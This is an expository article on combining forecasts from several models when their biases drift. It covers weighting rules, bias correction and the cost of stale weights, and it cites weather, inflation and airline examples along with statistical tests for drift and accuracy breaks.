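# Combining forecasts when the component models' biases change over time

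## Combined forecasts, weights and bias

A combined forecast is a weighted average of several forecasts of the same quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature at an airport or next year's inflation. The sources of these forecasts are called component models, and they may be physical simulations of the atmosphere, statistical equations, machine-learned models or people who answer surveys. A component's weight is its share in the average, and the weights normally sum to one. Weather services, central banks and epidemiologists combine forecasts, and some call the result a pool or an ensemble forecast.

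Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. Modern research starts with Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They objected to the habit among statisticians and businessmen of picking the better of two forecasts of an event and discarding the other. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information, because it uses variables that the other leaves out or because it assumes a different relationship between the variables. In the second case, they added, the combined forecast is not always better than the better of the two.

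Forecasters usually estimate the weights from the components' past errors. This works while the errors follow the same pattern, but the pattern often changes. For example, after an upgrade, a component that used to forecast temperatures a degree too warm may forecast them a degree too cold.

### Error, bias and mean squared error

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Many economists use the opposite sign. The bias of a model is its expected error, the amount by which its forecasts are too high or too low on average. Random error is the error minus the bias.

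Suppose a temperature model's errors on four days are +1, +3, +1 and +3 degrees. Their average is +2, which is the bias over those days. The leftovers are −1, +1, −1 and +1, with a variance of 1. The mean squared error (MSE), the usual score for a forecast, is (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and this equals the variance plus the squared bias, 1 + 2². The split holds in general. Write the error as e = b + u, where b is the bias and u is random error with mean zero and variance σ². Squaring gives b² + 2bu + u²; the middle term averages out to zero, which leaves

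MSE = b² + σ².

If the forecaster in the example subtracts 2 from every forecast, the MSE falls from 5 to 1. Subtracting a different constant can't reduce it further. In practice nobody knows b exactly, and an estimate from a few errors reflects chance as well as bias.

### Why averaging helps

If two unbiased models have uncorrelated errors, each with variance 1, the error of their simple average is half of one error plus half of the other, so its variance is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The average therefore has half the MSE of either model, and computing it doesn't require knowing which model is better.

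The variance halves only if the errors are uncorrelated. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2. For n equally good models whose errors all share this correlation, it is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which falls towards ρ as n grows.

| Correlation between errors | MSE of average, 2 models | MSE of average, 10 models | Limit with very many models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
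| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Real component models tend to fall in the lower rows because their makers use much the same data and similar methods. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, found strong dependence between forecasters' errors on inflation in the European Central Bank's survey. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, gathered 30 empirical comparisons in which the equally weighted average had errors about 12.5% smaller than the typical individual forecast, with a range of 3 to 24%. Averaging two independent models would halve the variance and so shrink the typical error by about 29%, more than in any of these comparisons.

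Bates and Granger's own example used monthly forecasts of the airline passenger miles flown in 1953, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the figures. One set of forecasts came from exponential smoothing (an average of past values that gives more weight to recent ones) and the other from a Box–Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past. Their MSEs were 196 and 188, while the simple average of the two had an MSE of 150. In July the errors partly cancelled, because one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average missed by only 7. In November both forecasts were 12 too high, so their average was too.

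### Three ways to set the weights

Equal weighting gives each of n component forecasts a weight of 1/n. The weights don't have to be estimated, and the rule has a strong record against more sophisticated methods.

A forecaster who wants to use past accuracy can start from the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased components with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, the best weight on the first is

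w₁ = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂).

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes, derives the optimal weights by setting the derivative of the combined variance to zero. With error variances of 1 and 4 and no correlation, the better model gets a weight of 0.8 and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either component's. At a correlation of 0.5, the better model's weight is exactly 1, so the poorer model contributes nothing. At 0.75, the weights are 1.25 and −0.25, and the negative weight on the poorer model subtracts some of the error that the two share.

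Weights like these swing a good deal with the estimated covariance, which is hard to pin down from a short record. Bates and Granger therefore also suggested ignoring it and weighting each component in inverse proportion to its past MSE:

wᵢ = (1/MSEᵢ) / (1/MSE₁ + … + 1/MSEₙ).

For MSEs of 1 and 4, this again gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For the two airline forecasts it gives 0.49 and 0.51, which are almost equal. According to Wang and colleagues, later tests on more series confirmed that combinations that ignored the correlations did better than those that estimated them. But the rule gives a noisy model and a precise but biased one the same weight whenever their MSEs are equal. The temperature model above, with its MSE of 5, would get a small weight, although subtracting 2 degrees would make it accurate.

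Regression is the remaining standard method. The forecaster regresses past outcomes y on the past forecasts f₁ and f₂,

y = a + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + random error,

and uses the fitted coefficients as weights. Dropping the constant a and forcing the weights to sum to one yields the minimum-variance weights again. Granger and Ramanathan, who compared three versions of the regression in 1984, recommended keeping the constant and leaving the weights free, and showed on forecasts of quarterly hog prices that this beat the usual sum-to-one rule both within and outside the sample. The constant is what deals with bias. If the weights do sum to one and the weighted average runs 2 too high, the regression sets a to −2. Clemen (1986) replied that restrictions can still pay for themselves in prediction, and found small gains from them when combining forecasts of US national product from four econometric models.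 A free regression on four components has five coefficients to learn from the same record, and every extra coefficient brings estimation error with it.

Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, showed that a large error common to the component models leaves the optimal weights unchanged but makes the gain from using them small, so the choice between these rules then matters little. Suppose again that the two models have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4. Equal weights give a combined variance of 1.25, which is 56% worse than the optimal 0.8. If both models also have a common error with variance 9, the optimal weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, but equal weights give a variance of 10.25 against the optimal 9.8, a loss of under 5%.

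Using fixed weights, estimated once on a training period, means assuming that the errors will go on behaving as they did, whichever rule produced the weights. The proofs need this assumption, since they take the components to be unbiased and their error variances to be stable over time. Statistical correction of weather forecasts commonly relies on the same assumption, that error and bias stay about the same from one year to the next (Hamill, 2017, *Changes in the Systematic Errors of Global Reforecasts*). The assumption did not hold even in the airline example, where the average of the two forecasts was 21 too low in March 1953 and 20 too low in April, then too high in every month from May to December, by 10 on average. Liu and Vasnev put the correlation between one month's combined error and the next month's at about 0.54.

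### What makes a bias drift

Bias drift is any change in a model's bias over time, and model updates are its most obvious cause. In March 2001 the US National Weather Service ran a revised version of its global weather model alongside the operational one and fed both into the regression equations that produce its local temperature forecasts. Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll report in *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes* that the revised version made the bias of those forecasts about 2°F colder at most lead times. The modellers found and fixed a mistake in the code for how snow reflects sunlight, but a rerun of February still showed a shift from about 1°F too warm to 0.5°F too cold. The service adopted the new version in May anyway because it got rid of many false alarms for tropical storms.

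An update can improve a model and still spoil every correction fitted to the old version. Such updates are not rare. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) tests statistical corrections to a German weather service model. The corrections were fitted to data that ended in 2015, and updates in March 2017, May 2018 and February 2021 drastically changed the model's systematic errors. An update can even change what a variable means. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, released a version of its model that passes part of the rain and snow in a column of air from one part of the code to another. This changed the meaning of "convective precipitation" in the output, and ECMWF had to rebuild the rainfall calibration that relied on it.

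A model can also stay fixed while its input data change. Hamill examined daily forecasts since 1985 that the US weather service had produced with one frozen model version. From 2011 on, a different system supplied the forecasts' starting conditions, which are estimates of the current atmosphere. Over the central United States, the warm-season dewpoint (a measure of moisture) in those starting conditions jumped by 1 to 3°C relative to a stable reference. This strongly affected one-day forecasts of the energy available to thunderstorms, but the effect had largely faded five days ahead and was not apparent in rainfall. According to the review *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), the effects of model changes are likewise likely to vary a great deal with the weather variable and the context.

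A forecaster's bias can change because the series being forecast changes, even if the forecasting method stays the same. A method fitted while inflation was around 2% will forecast too low when inflation climbs to 8%. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* tests whether errors in professional inflation forecasts were related to the revisions forecasters had just made. The link was significant over the full sample. In the 160 quarters of the Great Moderation, a long calm period, the correlation was only about 0.07 in absolute value, with a standard error of 0.14. One of the other periods had only eight observations, so the size of the link outside the Great Moderation is uncertain.

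Biases also change with the seasons. ECMWF has studied an air temperature error that its model develops over the northern continents in June, July and August. Knopf (2025), in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes biases in machine-learned weather models that vary by season and region and grow with lead time.

The forecasters taking part in a survey change from round to round. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, counted an average of 34 participants per round in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1992 and 2006. Of these, 9 were missing four quarters later, and about 10 others had taken their place. People who expect high inflation in one round tend to expect it in the next, so turnover can move the average even when nobody changes their mind. In the paper's example, four forecasters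 expect inflation of 4, 4, 2 and 2%, an average of 3%. The average rises to 3.3% if one of the low forecasters skips the next round and falls to 2.7% if one of the high ones does. In the European survey, Johnson and colleagues found that turnover was often greatest when the economy was under stress, which is when readers most need to know whether a change in the average reflects a change in expectations.

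### Shapes of drift, and shared against separate bias

Updates, new input data and changes of forecaster tend to change the bias abruptly. Seasonal bias follows a cycle, which a yearly average can hide. A model that runs 2 degrees too warm all summer and 2 degrees too cold all winter has an average error of zero over the year, but the cycle adds 4 to its mean squared error.

Gradual changes in bias are harder to notice than sudden ones. *Sequential model confidence sets* simulates three forecasters of the same random quantity. One is always 0.6 too high. Another starts almost unbiased, and its bias grows by 0.008 per step. The third starts about 1 too high, and its bias shrinks by 0.2% per step. The worsening forecaster is the least biased until step 75, the constant one until about step 255, and the improving one from then on. Measured by total loss since the start, however, the worsening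 forecaster leads until step 153, and the improving one takes the lead only at step 550, nearly 300 steps after it became the least biased.

It also matters whether the components' biases change together. Common bias is the part that all components share, and model-specific bias is the part that differs between them. If two models run 3 and 1 too high, their common bias is +2 and their specific biases are +1 and −1. Specific biases of opposite sign cancel in an average, but common bias remains in full whenever the weights sum to one. Updating a model usually changes only that model's bias, though models that start from the same estimate of the atmosphere can pick up the same new bias from it. A change in the quantity being forecast is more likely to affect all the components at once. In each of the last four months of 1953, both airline forecasts were between 7 and 13 too high, so any average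 of the two would have been at least 7 too high.

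## Why fixed weights fail when biases move

The formula for the minimum-variance weights assumes that the component models are unbiased. If they aren't, the best weights also depend on the biases, so they change when the biases do.

### The combined MSE with the biases included

Take two models whose errors again split into bias and random error, e₁ = b₁ + u₁ and e₂ = b₂ + u₂. If the weights sum to one, the error of the combined forecast is w₁e₁ + w₂e₂. Its bias is w₁b₁ + w₂b₂, and its MSE is the variance plus the square of that bias:

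MSE = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂σ₁₂ + (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂)².

Matrix notation keeps this short for any number of models. Let w be the column of weights, b the column of biases and Σ the square table of variances and covariances of the random errors. A prime turns a column into a row. Then

MSE = w′Σw + (w′b)² = w′Sw, where S = Σ + bb′.

A forecaster can compute S directly from past errors. Each diagonal entry, σᵢ² + bᵢ², is a model's MSE, and each off-diagonal entry, σᵢⱼ + bᵢbⱼ, is the average product of two models' errors. Weights fitted to past errors without first removing the bias are therefore fitted to S, so they depend on the biases of the training period.

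Minimising w′Sw with weights that sum to one gives w* = S⁻¹1 / (1′S⁻¹1), where 1 is a column of ones. For two models, this is the usual two-model formula with each model's MSE in place of its error variance and S₁₂ in place of the covariance.

Suppose the random errors of two models are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. During the training period, model 1 is unbiased and model 2 forecasts 2 too high on average. The models' MSEs are 1 and 5, and S₁₂ is zero. The best weights are 5/6 and 1/6, and the combined MSE is (25 × 1 + 1 × 5)/36 = 0.83. Weighting by inverse MSE gives the same answer here. Because the models have equal random error variance, model 2 gets less weight only because of its bias.

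### What stale weights cost

Now let the biases change, and let S be the new matrix and w* the new best weights. The forecaster still uses the old weights w. Write the gap between them as d = w − w*. Substituting w* + d for w gives

w′Sw = w*′Sw* + 2d′Sw* + d′Sd.

The middle term is zero. At the best weights, moving a little weight from one model to another can't change the MSE to first order, since otherwise that move or its reverse would reduce it. All the entries of Sw* must then be equal. The entries of d sum to zero because both sets of weights sum to one, so d′Sw* is zero. The MSE is therefore the best attainable MSE plus a penalty of d′Sd.

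If the biases in the example swap from (0, 2) to (2, 0), the best weights become 1/6 and 5/6. The old weights then have d = (2/3, −2/3) and a penalty of (4/9) × (5 + 1) = 2.67, so their MSE is 0.83 + 2.67 = 3.5. Equal weights are half as far from the new best weights. Since the penalty grows with the square of the gap, theirs is a quarter as large, 0.67, and their MSE is 1.5.

Equal weights give an expected squared error of 1.5 whichever model has the bias. The fitted weights give 0.83 if the biases stay the same and 3.5 if they swap, so they are the better choice on average when the chance of a swap is below one in four.

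Breaks may hit heavily weighted methods more often than the training record suggests. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, point out that a method may have done well only because no break has hit it yet. Fitting then gives that method an above-average weight, and if a break hits it later, the combined forecast does worse than the simple average would have done.

The same penalty applies when the weights are wrong because the forecaster estimated them from a short record. Economists call the strong performance of equal weights the "forecast combination puzzle", and according to Wang and colleagues, most explanations centre on such estimation errors. Drift adds a second source of error to d, which a longer training record doesn't remove and may even make worse if the biases moved halfway through.

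With real data, the more accurate of two forecasts can become the less accurate one. Hendry and Clements reworked an example from Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, an output index for the British gas, electricity and water industries. For each year from 1950 to 1965, they fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the earlier years and extended both by one year. The index rose by about 4 points a year until 1960 and by 7 points a year after that. The table shows average errors and MSEs calculated from their yearly figures. As before, a positive error means the forecast was too high.

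| | Straight line | Exponential curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, 1950–60 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| MSE, 1950–60 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Average error, 1961–65 | −6.6 | −0.5 |
| MSE, 1961–65 | 47.6 | 2.8 |

The weights that minimise the MSE over 1950–60 are 0.93 on the line and 0.07 on the curve. For 1961–65, these weights give an MSE of 42, compared with 15 for equal weights and 2.8 for the curve alone. Inverse-MSE weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 29. Five forecasts are a short test and both methods are crude, but the results are in the same order as in the invented example, and for the same reason.

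### What weights can do about bias

Even up-to-date weights correct bias poorly. With biases of (0, 2), the best weights lower the MSE to 0.83. Subtracting 2 from every forecast of model 2 and then averaging equally lowers it to 0.5, the same as for two unbiased models.

Write c for the common bias and sᵢ for the specific bias of model i. If the weights sum to one, the combined bias is

c + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ.

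Weights that sum to one change only the contribution of the biases specific to each model, so any bias the models share remains. If both models in the example forecast 2 too high, every such set of weights leaves a bias of 2, and the lowest possible MSE is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5.

If no weight is negative, the combined bias must lie between the smallest and the largest component bias. It can reach zero only if some component runs too high and another too low, or if one is unbiased and takes all the weight. With biases of −1 and 2, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel them exactly. The biases also had opposite signs in the British example, where over the full sixteen years the line ran 2.1 too low on average and the curve 1.1 too high. Hendry and Clements found that a weight of 0.16 on the line reduced the sum of squared errors from 84.4 for the curve alone to 78.8. They then corrected each forecast by subtracting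 its average past error. The corrected curve alone had a sum of 77.0, and giving the corrected line any positive weight increased it, so the earlier gain from combining had come from offsetting biases.

When all the biases have the same sign, only a negative weight can cancel them, but it also increases the variance. If the biases are 2 and 4, weights of 2 and −1 give a combined bias of 4 − 4 = 0 but a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the MSE is no better than that of model 1 alone. The MSE is lowest with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which leave a bias of 1 and a variance of 2.5, for an MSE of 3.5. Without a negative weight, the lowest possible MSE is 5, from using model 1 alone. The improvement depends on model 2 remaining almost exactly twice as biased as model 1. If an update removes only model 2's bias, the weights of 1.5 and −0.5 produce a bias of 3 and an MSE of 11.5, although neither model's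 own MSE is above 5.

Weights that don't sum to one can reduce a bias the models share, but only by scaling the forecasts. Suppose outcomes average 10 and the forecasts average 12. Weights that sum to 10/12 bring the average back to 10. If outcomes later rise to 20 and the models still run 2 too high, the combined forecast is 18.3, or 1.7 too low. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) observe in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* that some scaling factor can always make the average forecast unbiased at a given moment. That factor changes with the level of the outcome, so a fixed one creates a new bias whenever that level changes.

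In *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) analyse how the usual constraints affect bias and variance, assuming that the expected outcome equals a constant plus some fixed weighted sum of the component forecasts. If that constant isn't zero, every kind of weighting they consider gives a biased combined forecast, except a regression that includes a constant. If it is zero, the bias of regression-based weights tends to grow as the constraints tighten. It is largest for weights that must be positive and sum to one, smaller for weights that satisfy only one of those conditions, and smallest for free weights. Variance tends to fall as the constraints tighten. A free regression with a constant has the most variance, because it estimates the most parameters, and a sum-to-one regression has less. This trade-off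 is why Clemen could disagree with Granger and Ramanathan about restricting the weights.

These proofs assume that the constant and the ideal weights are the same on all the training dates and on the date of the forecast, which rules out bias drift. Zou and colleagues also propose choosing among the constraints by comparing the lengths of the prediction intervals that they produce. Their procedure first divides the sample at random into three parts. A random division mixes early and late dates, so it can't reveal that a constraint which suited the early dates no longer suits the late ones.

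### The frozen intercept

Clements (2017) writes that a constant in the regression easily accommodates bias. However, the constant corrects for the bias in the training period, which may change afterwards.

Keep the weights summing to one and fit y = a + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂. Least squares sets the average residual to zero, so the constant must equal minus the weighted average of the models' mean training errors, a = −(w₁b̄₁ + w₂b̄₂). Putting this back into the equation gives

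combined forecast = w₁(f₁ − b̄₁) + w₂(f₂ − b̄₂).

Hendry and Clements show in general that a sum-to-one regression with a constant is equivalent to subtracting from each component its average error over the training period and then combining the corrected forecasts. They argue that a fair test should compare the combined forecast with the corrected components, but that researchers usually compare it with the uncorrected ones and so credit the weights with improvements that came from the bias correction. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Bates and Granger had already separated the two steps, checking each set of forecasts for bias and correcting for the average bias before weighting them.

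Once the constant has dealt with the bias, the fitted weights depend only on Σ. Bias drift then no longer makes the weights stale. It makes the constant stale instead, and if the biases move from b̄ to b, the MSE becomes

w′Σw + (w′(b − b̄))².

The extra mean squared error is the square of the weighted average change in bias. Capistrán and Timmermann stress that the constant absorbs bias however unevenly the models share it. How the models share the change doesn't matter either, so the extra error is the same whether one model with half the weight drifts by 2 or both models drift by 1.

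In the running example, the regression gives equal weights and a constant of −1, and the training MSE is 0.5. Now suppose an update to model 2 removes its bias, so that the biases become (0, 0). The fixed constant still subtracts 1 from an average that is no longer too high. The combined forecast now runs 1 too low, and its MSE triples to 1.5, even though model 2's own MSE has fallen from 5 to 1.

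The table compares this with other rules for the same two models and adds a case in which both run 2 higher than before.

| Rule | No change: (0, 2) | Biases swap: (2, 0) | Model 2 cured: (0, 0) | Both rise by 2: (2, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old fitted weights 5/6 and 1/6, no bias term | 0.83 | 3.50 | 0.72 | 6.17 |
| Equal weights, no bias term | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 |
| Equal weights, old biases subtracted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
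| Refitted weights summing to one, no bias term | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Equal weights, current biases subtracted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A forecaster can set any of the first three rules once and leave it alone, but none of them is best in every column. A forecaster who never corrected anything does best when model 2 loses its bias, which is also the only change that makes the frozen correction worse than no correction. Refitted weights are never worse than stale ones, and Diebold and Pauly (1986), in *Structural change and the combination of forecasts*, also found in simulations that weights that change over time help when the components change. But refitting never beats removing the current biases, and when the biases rise together, most of the added error remains after refitting. The last two rows assume that the forecaster knows the new biases exactly, but in practice estimating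 them takes data that arrive only after the change.

The British series contains a real example of a model whose bias nearly disappeared. The exponential curve's forecasts were 1.8 too high on average up to 1960, so a forecaster at the end of that year might reasonably have subtracted 1.8 from its later forecasts. But the bias had nearly vanished by 1961–65, and the correction would have raised the curve's MSE for those years from 2.8 to 7.7.

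### When fixed weights survive

Fixed weights lose little accuracy when biases drift only slightly. If two unbiased models have uncorrelated errors of variance 1 and weights of one half each, and one model then acquires a bias δ, the penalty d′Sd for keeping those weights is δ⁴/(4(2 + δ²)). The penalty is 0.67 for a bias of 2, or 80% of the best attainable MSE. It falls to 0.083 (12.5%) for a bias of 1 and 0.007 (about 1%) for a bias of 0.5. For small δ it is roughly proportional to δ⁴, so halving the drift divides the penalty by about 16.

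Refitting the weights also adds error, and it can easily add more than outdated weights do. In the same two-model case, estimating the weights from m independent past errors raises the expected MSE by roughly 0.5/m. With 20 errors that is 0.025, more than three times the increase from keeping the old weights after a drift of 0.5. The forecaster would need about 70 errors from after the drift before refitting lowered the expected MSE. In total, a bias of 0.5 in one model adds 0.0625 to the MSE of the average, and even perfect refitting would remove only about a ninth of that.

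Equal weights also still beat both components after a moderate drift. With one biased model, the average has an MSE of 0.5 + δ²/4, which is below the unbiased model's 1 as long as δ² is below 2, or the bias is less than about 1.4 standard deviations of the random error. Hendry and Clements find the same threshold for two models of equal quality that each leave out a variable the other includes. When the mean of one omitted variable jumps, the model without it becomes biased. The average still beats both models unless the squared bias is more than twice the variance that each model's omission caused before the jump. This result assumes that the omitted variables are uncorrelated, and correlation changes the threshold.

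A large common random error shrinks the relative cost of stale weights, just as it shrinks the relative gain from optimal ones. In the swap example, a shared error with variance 9 would leave the penalty at 2.67 but raise the best attainable MSE from 0.83 to 9.83. The penalty would then be 27% of the best attainable MSE, down from more than 300%.

If all the components drift together, the old weights may remain the best ones even as the forecast gets worse. This holds exactly when the components have equal biases before the drift and equal biases after it, because all weights that sum to one then give the same combined bias. In the last column of the table, the components began with different biases, so the common rise changed the best weights from 5/6 and 1/6 to 1.5 and −0.5. Hendry and Clements note that when a break in the quantity being forecast comes after the forecasts have been announced,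 all the methods usually fail in the same direction, and averaging neither solves the problem nor makes it worse. Some methods then keep failing in that direction for many periods, while others recover quickly. The biases then differ between models, and weights fitted before the break can favour the models that recover slowly.

Opposite drifts can also cancel, depending on the weights. In the swap example, model 1's bias rose by 2 and model 2's fell by 2, so the bias of the equally weighted average stayed at 1 and a frozen constant of −1 still removed it exactly. With weights of 5/6 and 1/6, model 2's bias would have had to fall by 10 to offset the same rise in model 1's.

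If the components' biases drift independently, the drifts are more likely to partly cancel when there are more components. Suppose each bias shifts by a random amount with mean zero and variance τ². The squared shift in the combined bias then averages τ² times the sum of the squared weights. With ten equal weights, that is a tenth of τ². With a weight of 0.7 on one component and the rest spread equally over the other nine, it is half of τ². Drifts with a shared cause don't average out in this way.

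## Measuring drift and testing remedies on past forecasts

The accuracy a combined forecast loses to drift depends on how far its components' biases move and how soon the forecaster notices. The forecaster can use a record of past forecasts to measure both and to test remedies before relying on them.

### The archive

Each entry in the archive should hold one forecast exactly as the component model issued it, with its date, its lead time (the time between the forecast and the period it covers) and the version of the model that produced it. The entry should also include the outcome as first published and every later revision, with their publication dates. A forecaster can use these dates to work out what information was available on a given day. For a survey, a list of who answered in each round can replace the model version.

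Bias often depends on lead time, so each lead time needs to be analyzed separately. If an archive holds mostly one-day forecasts in its early years and mostly five-day forecasts later, the average error can shift even though no model has changed.

Reforecasts, made by running today's model over old dates, are a good way to learn the current version's bias, but they hide drift because a single version produced all of them. Suppose a temperature model ran one degree too warm until an upgrade and has run one degree too cold since. Its reforecasts are one degree too cold throughout, so a fixed correction of one degree appears to work perfectly on every past date. But a forecaster still using the pre-upgrade correction would have been 2 degrees too cold the day after the upgrade. Reforecast errors are also too small for a machine-learned or statistical model whose training data include the old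 dates, because the model has already been fitted to those outcomes.

Archives of past forecasts also have gaps. The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a public store of epidemic forecasts that opened in March 2020, holds forecasts from 69 models. Some teams started late, stopped early, missed many weeks or always submitted on a different weekday from the rest. For a case study of weekly deaths, *Sequential model confidence sets* kept only six models that it could compare without filling gaps. A forecaster who averages whatever is available each week should also compute the average error for a fixed group of models, since otherwise a change in which models are included can look like drift.

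### Telling drift from noise

For each model and lead time, the forecaster plots the mean error over a rolling window of m forecasts, with a band of two standard errors on either side. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the standard error of their mean is σ/√m. A bias shift of 0.5σ equals two standard errors when 0.5σ = 2σ/√m, so m = 16.

Forecast errors are often correlated over time. If each error has a correlation of ρ with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The errors of the averaged airline forecasts had a correlation of about 0.54, so the factor is 3.35 and the number of errors needed rises from 16 to about 54, or four and a half years of monthly forecasts.

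After 16 independent errors, the forecaster still misses the change about half the time, because the estimated shift is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. Detecting the change four times out of five takes about 32 independent errors, or 108 errors with the airline correlation. Long lead times make correlation almost unavoidable. For example, two forecasts of growth over the next four quarters, issued one quarter apart, share three quarters, so a surprise in any of those affects both errors.

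Checking many windows increases the risk of detecting drift where there is none. A window's mean error will fall more than two standard errors from its true value about 5% of the time by chance. Over 20 separate windows, the chance that this happens at least once is about 60%. A test that scans the whole record therefore needs a higher threshold than a test of one window chosen in advance.

Scanning is still worthwhile, because biases of opposite sign can cancel over a long record. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, examined two-quarter-ahead forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980. The usual test regresses the error on a constant and the forecast and checks whether both coefficients are zero. Over the full sample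 it gave p-values of 0.81 and 0.80, showing no sign of bias. Rossi then repeated the test in rolling windows, compared the largest test statistic with a threshold that allows for the repetition, and rejected unbiasedness for both sets.

The next step is to separate common bias from model-specific bias. On each date, the components' average error estimates the common part, and each component's difference from that average estimates its specific part. The specific part is often much easier to measure. Suppose two models' errors each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between their errors has a variance of only 0.2, so if one model's bias shifts by 0.5, the mean difference reaches two standard errors after about 4 forecasts. If both biases shift by 0.5, the difference doesn't change, and the shift in the models' average error takes about 16 forecasts to reach two standard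 errors.

With only two models, you can't tell from the difference between their forecasts which one's bias changed. With three or more, the model that changed usually stands out, although its shift also moves the average. If one of three models shifts up by 3, the estimated common bias rises by 1, and the two unchanged models appear to have dropped by 1 each. A dated log of model updates helps identify which model changed.

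A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better than a rolling mean for finding when a shift began. The forecaster subtracts the old bias b₀ from each error and plots the running total. While the bias stays at b₀, the total wanders around zero. After a shift, it climbs or falls at a steady rate equal to the size of the shift, so the bend in the line shows when the bias changed. For the straight-line forecasts of British output, with b₀ set to zero, the total was about −1 at the end of 1960 and −34 by 1965.

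For an automatic alarm, the forecaster divides each deviation by σ, subtracts a small allowance k and restarts the total at zero whenever it would go negative:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (eₜ − b₀)/σ − k).

The alarm goes off when C passes a limit, and a mirror-image total detects shifts in the other direction. With k = 0.25 and a limit of 8, independent normal errors set off a false alarm about once in 370 forecasts on average. A shift of half a standard deviation sets off the alarm after about 29 forecasts. Positively correlated errors cause false alarms much more often, so they need a higher limit.

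### Tests for a change in accuracy

Drift in a model's bias matters to users only because of the forecast errors it causes. Rossi shows that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change, and so recommends testing the forecasts directly.

*Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2005) compares a model's errors after fitting with its errors during fitting. It defines the surprise loss on each date as the squared error (or other loss) of the forecast minus the average loss in the estimation sample. If the model is reliable, the surprise losses average about zero. The test divides their mean by its standard error, and a large positive ratio indicates a breakdown. The estimation sample can stay fixed, roll forward or keep growing, to match the forecaster's practice. The test found some evidence of a breakdown in forecasts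 of US inflation from unemployment, and the paper links the breakdown to the volatility of inflation and to changes in Federal Reserve policy.

The breakdown test suits a combination with a frozen constant. In the earlier example, the MSE was 0.5 in training and rose to 1.5 after an update removed one model's bias, so the average surprise loss is 1. But squared errors are noisy. With normal errors, the average surprise loss takes about 10 forecasts to reach two standard errors, while the mean error, which has moved by 1, takes only 2. The test also reacts to a rise in random variance, which no bias correction can fix. Using the error itself as the loss makes it a test for bias.

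Combination weights depend on the models' relative accuracy, which needs a separate test. The standard one, the Diebold–Mariano test, averages the difference between two forecasts' squared errors over the whole record, so it can miss cases where the models take turns being more accurate. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test, which averages the differences in rolling windows, scales each average by an estimate of its noise and compares the largest absolute value with a simulated threshold. Their one-time reversal test checks for a single large switch in relative accuracy at an unknown date.

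Researchers disagree about how far to trust these tests. Rossi applied the fluctuation test to the pound–dollar exchange rate, comparing a random walk, which predicts no change, with a model based on the interest-rate gap between the two countries. Their MSEs over the full sample were almost equal (0.0245 and 0.0249), but the test indicated that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s. Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, reran the 2010 tests after properly accounting for autocorrelation in the loss differences. They found that the models' relative accuracy had changed, but the interest-rate model was not significantly better in any part of the sample.

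Martins and Perron found that allowing for too little autocorrelation made every test reject equal accuracy about 70% of the time when it was true, in simulations where the loss difference had a correlation of 0.75 from one date to the next. A proper allowance cut this to between 5 and 10% for the 2010 tests, but it also made them less able to detect real breaks, because a break in the loss differences looks like autocorrelation and inflates the noise estimate. In one simulated design, the fluctuation test with a window covering 70% of the record never detected a switch more than about 37% of the time, however large the switch, while a window of 30% reached about 90%. Martins and Perron prefer UDmax, which tests for up to five breaks in the mean loss difference and had a detection rate that approached 100% in every design. It detects only change, so a forecaster who finds none still needs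 the Diebold–Mariano test to check for a constant gap in accuracy.

The fluctuation test needs a window length and a forecast horizon fixed in advance, whereas *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) scans jointly over unknown intervals and horizons. Changes in volatility can distort the tests, so *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* adds CUSUM versions and uses a bootstrap to make them robust to these changes.

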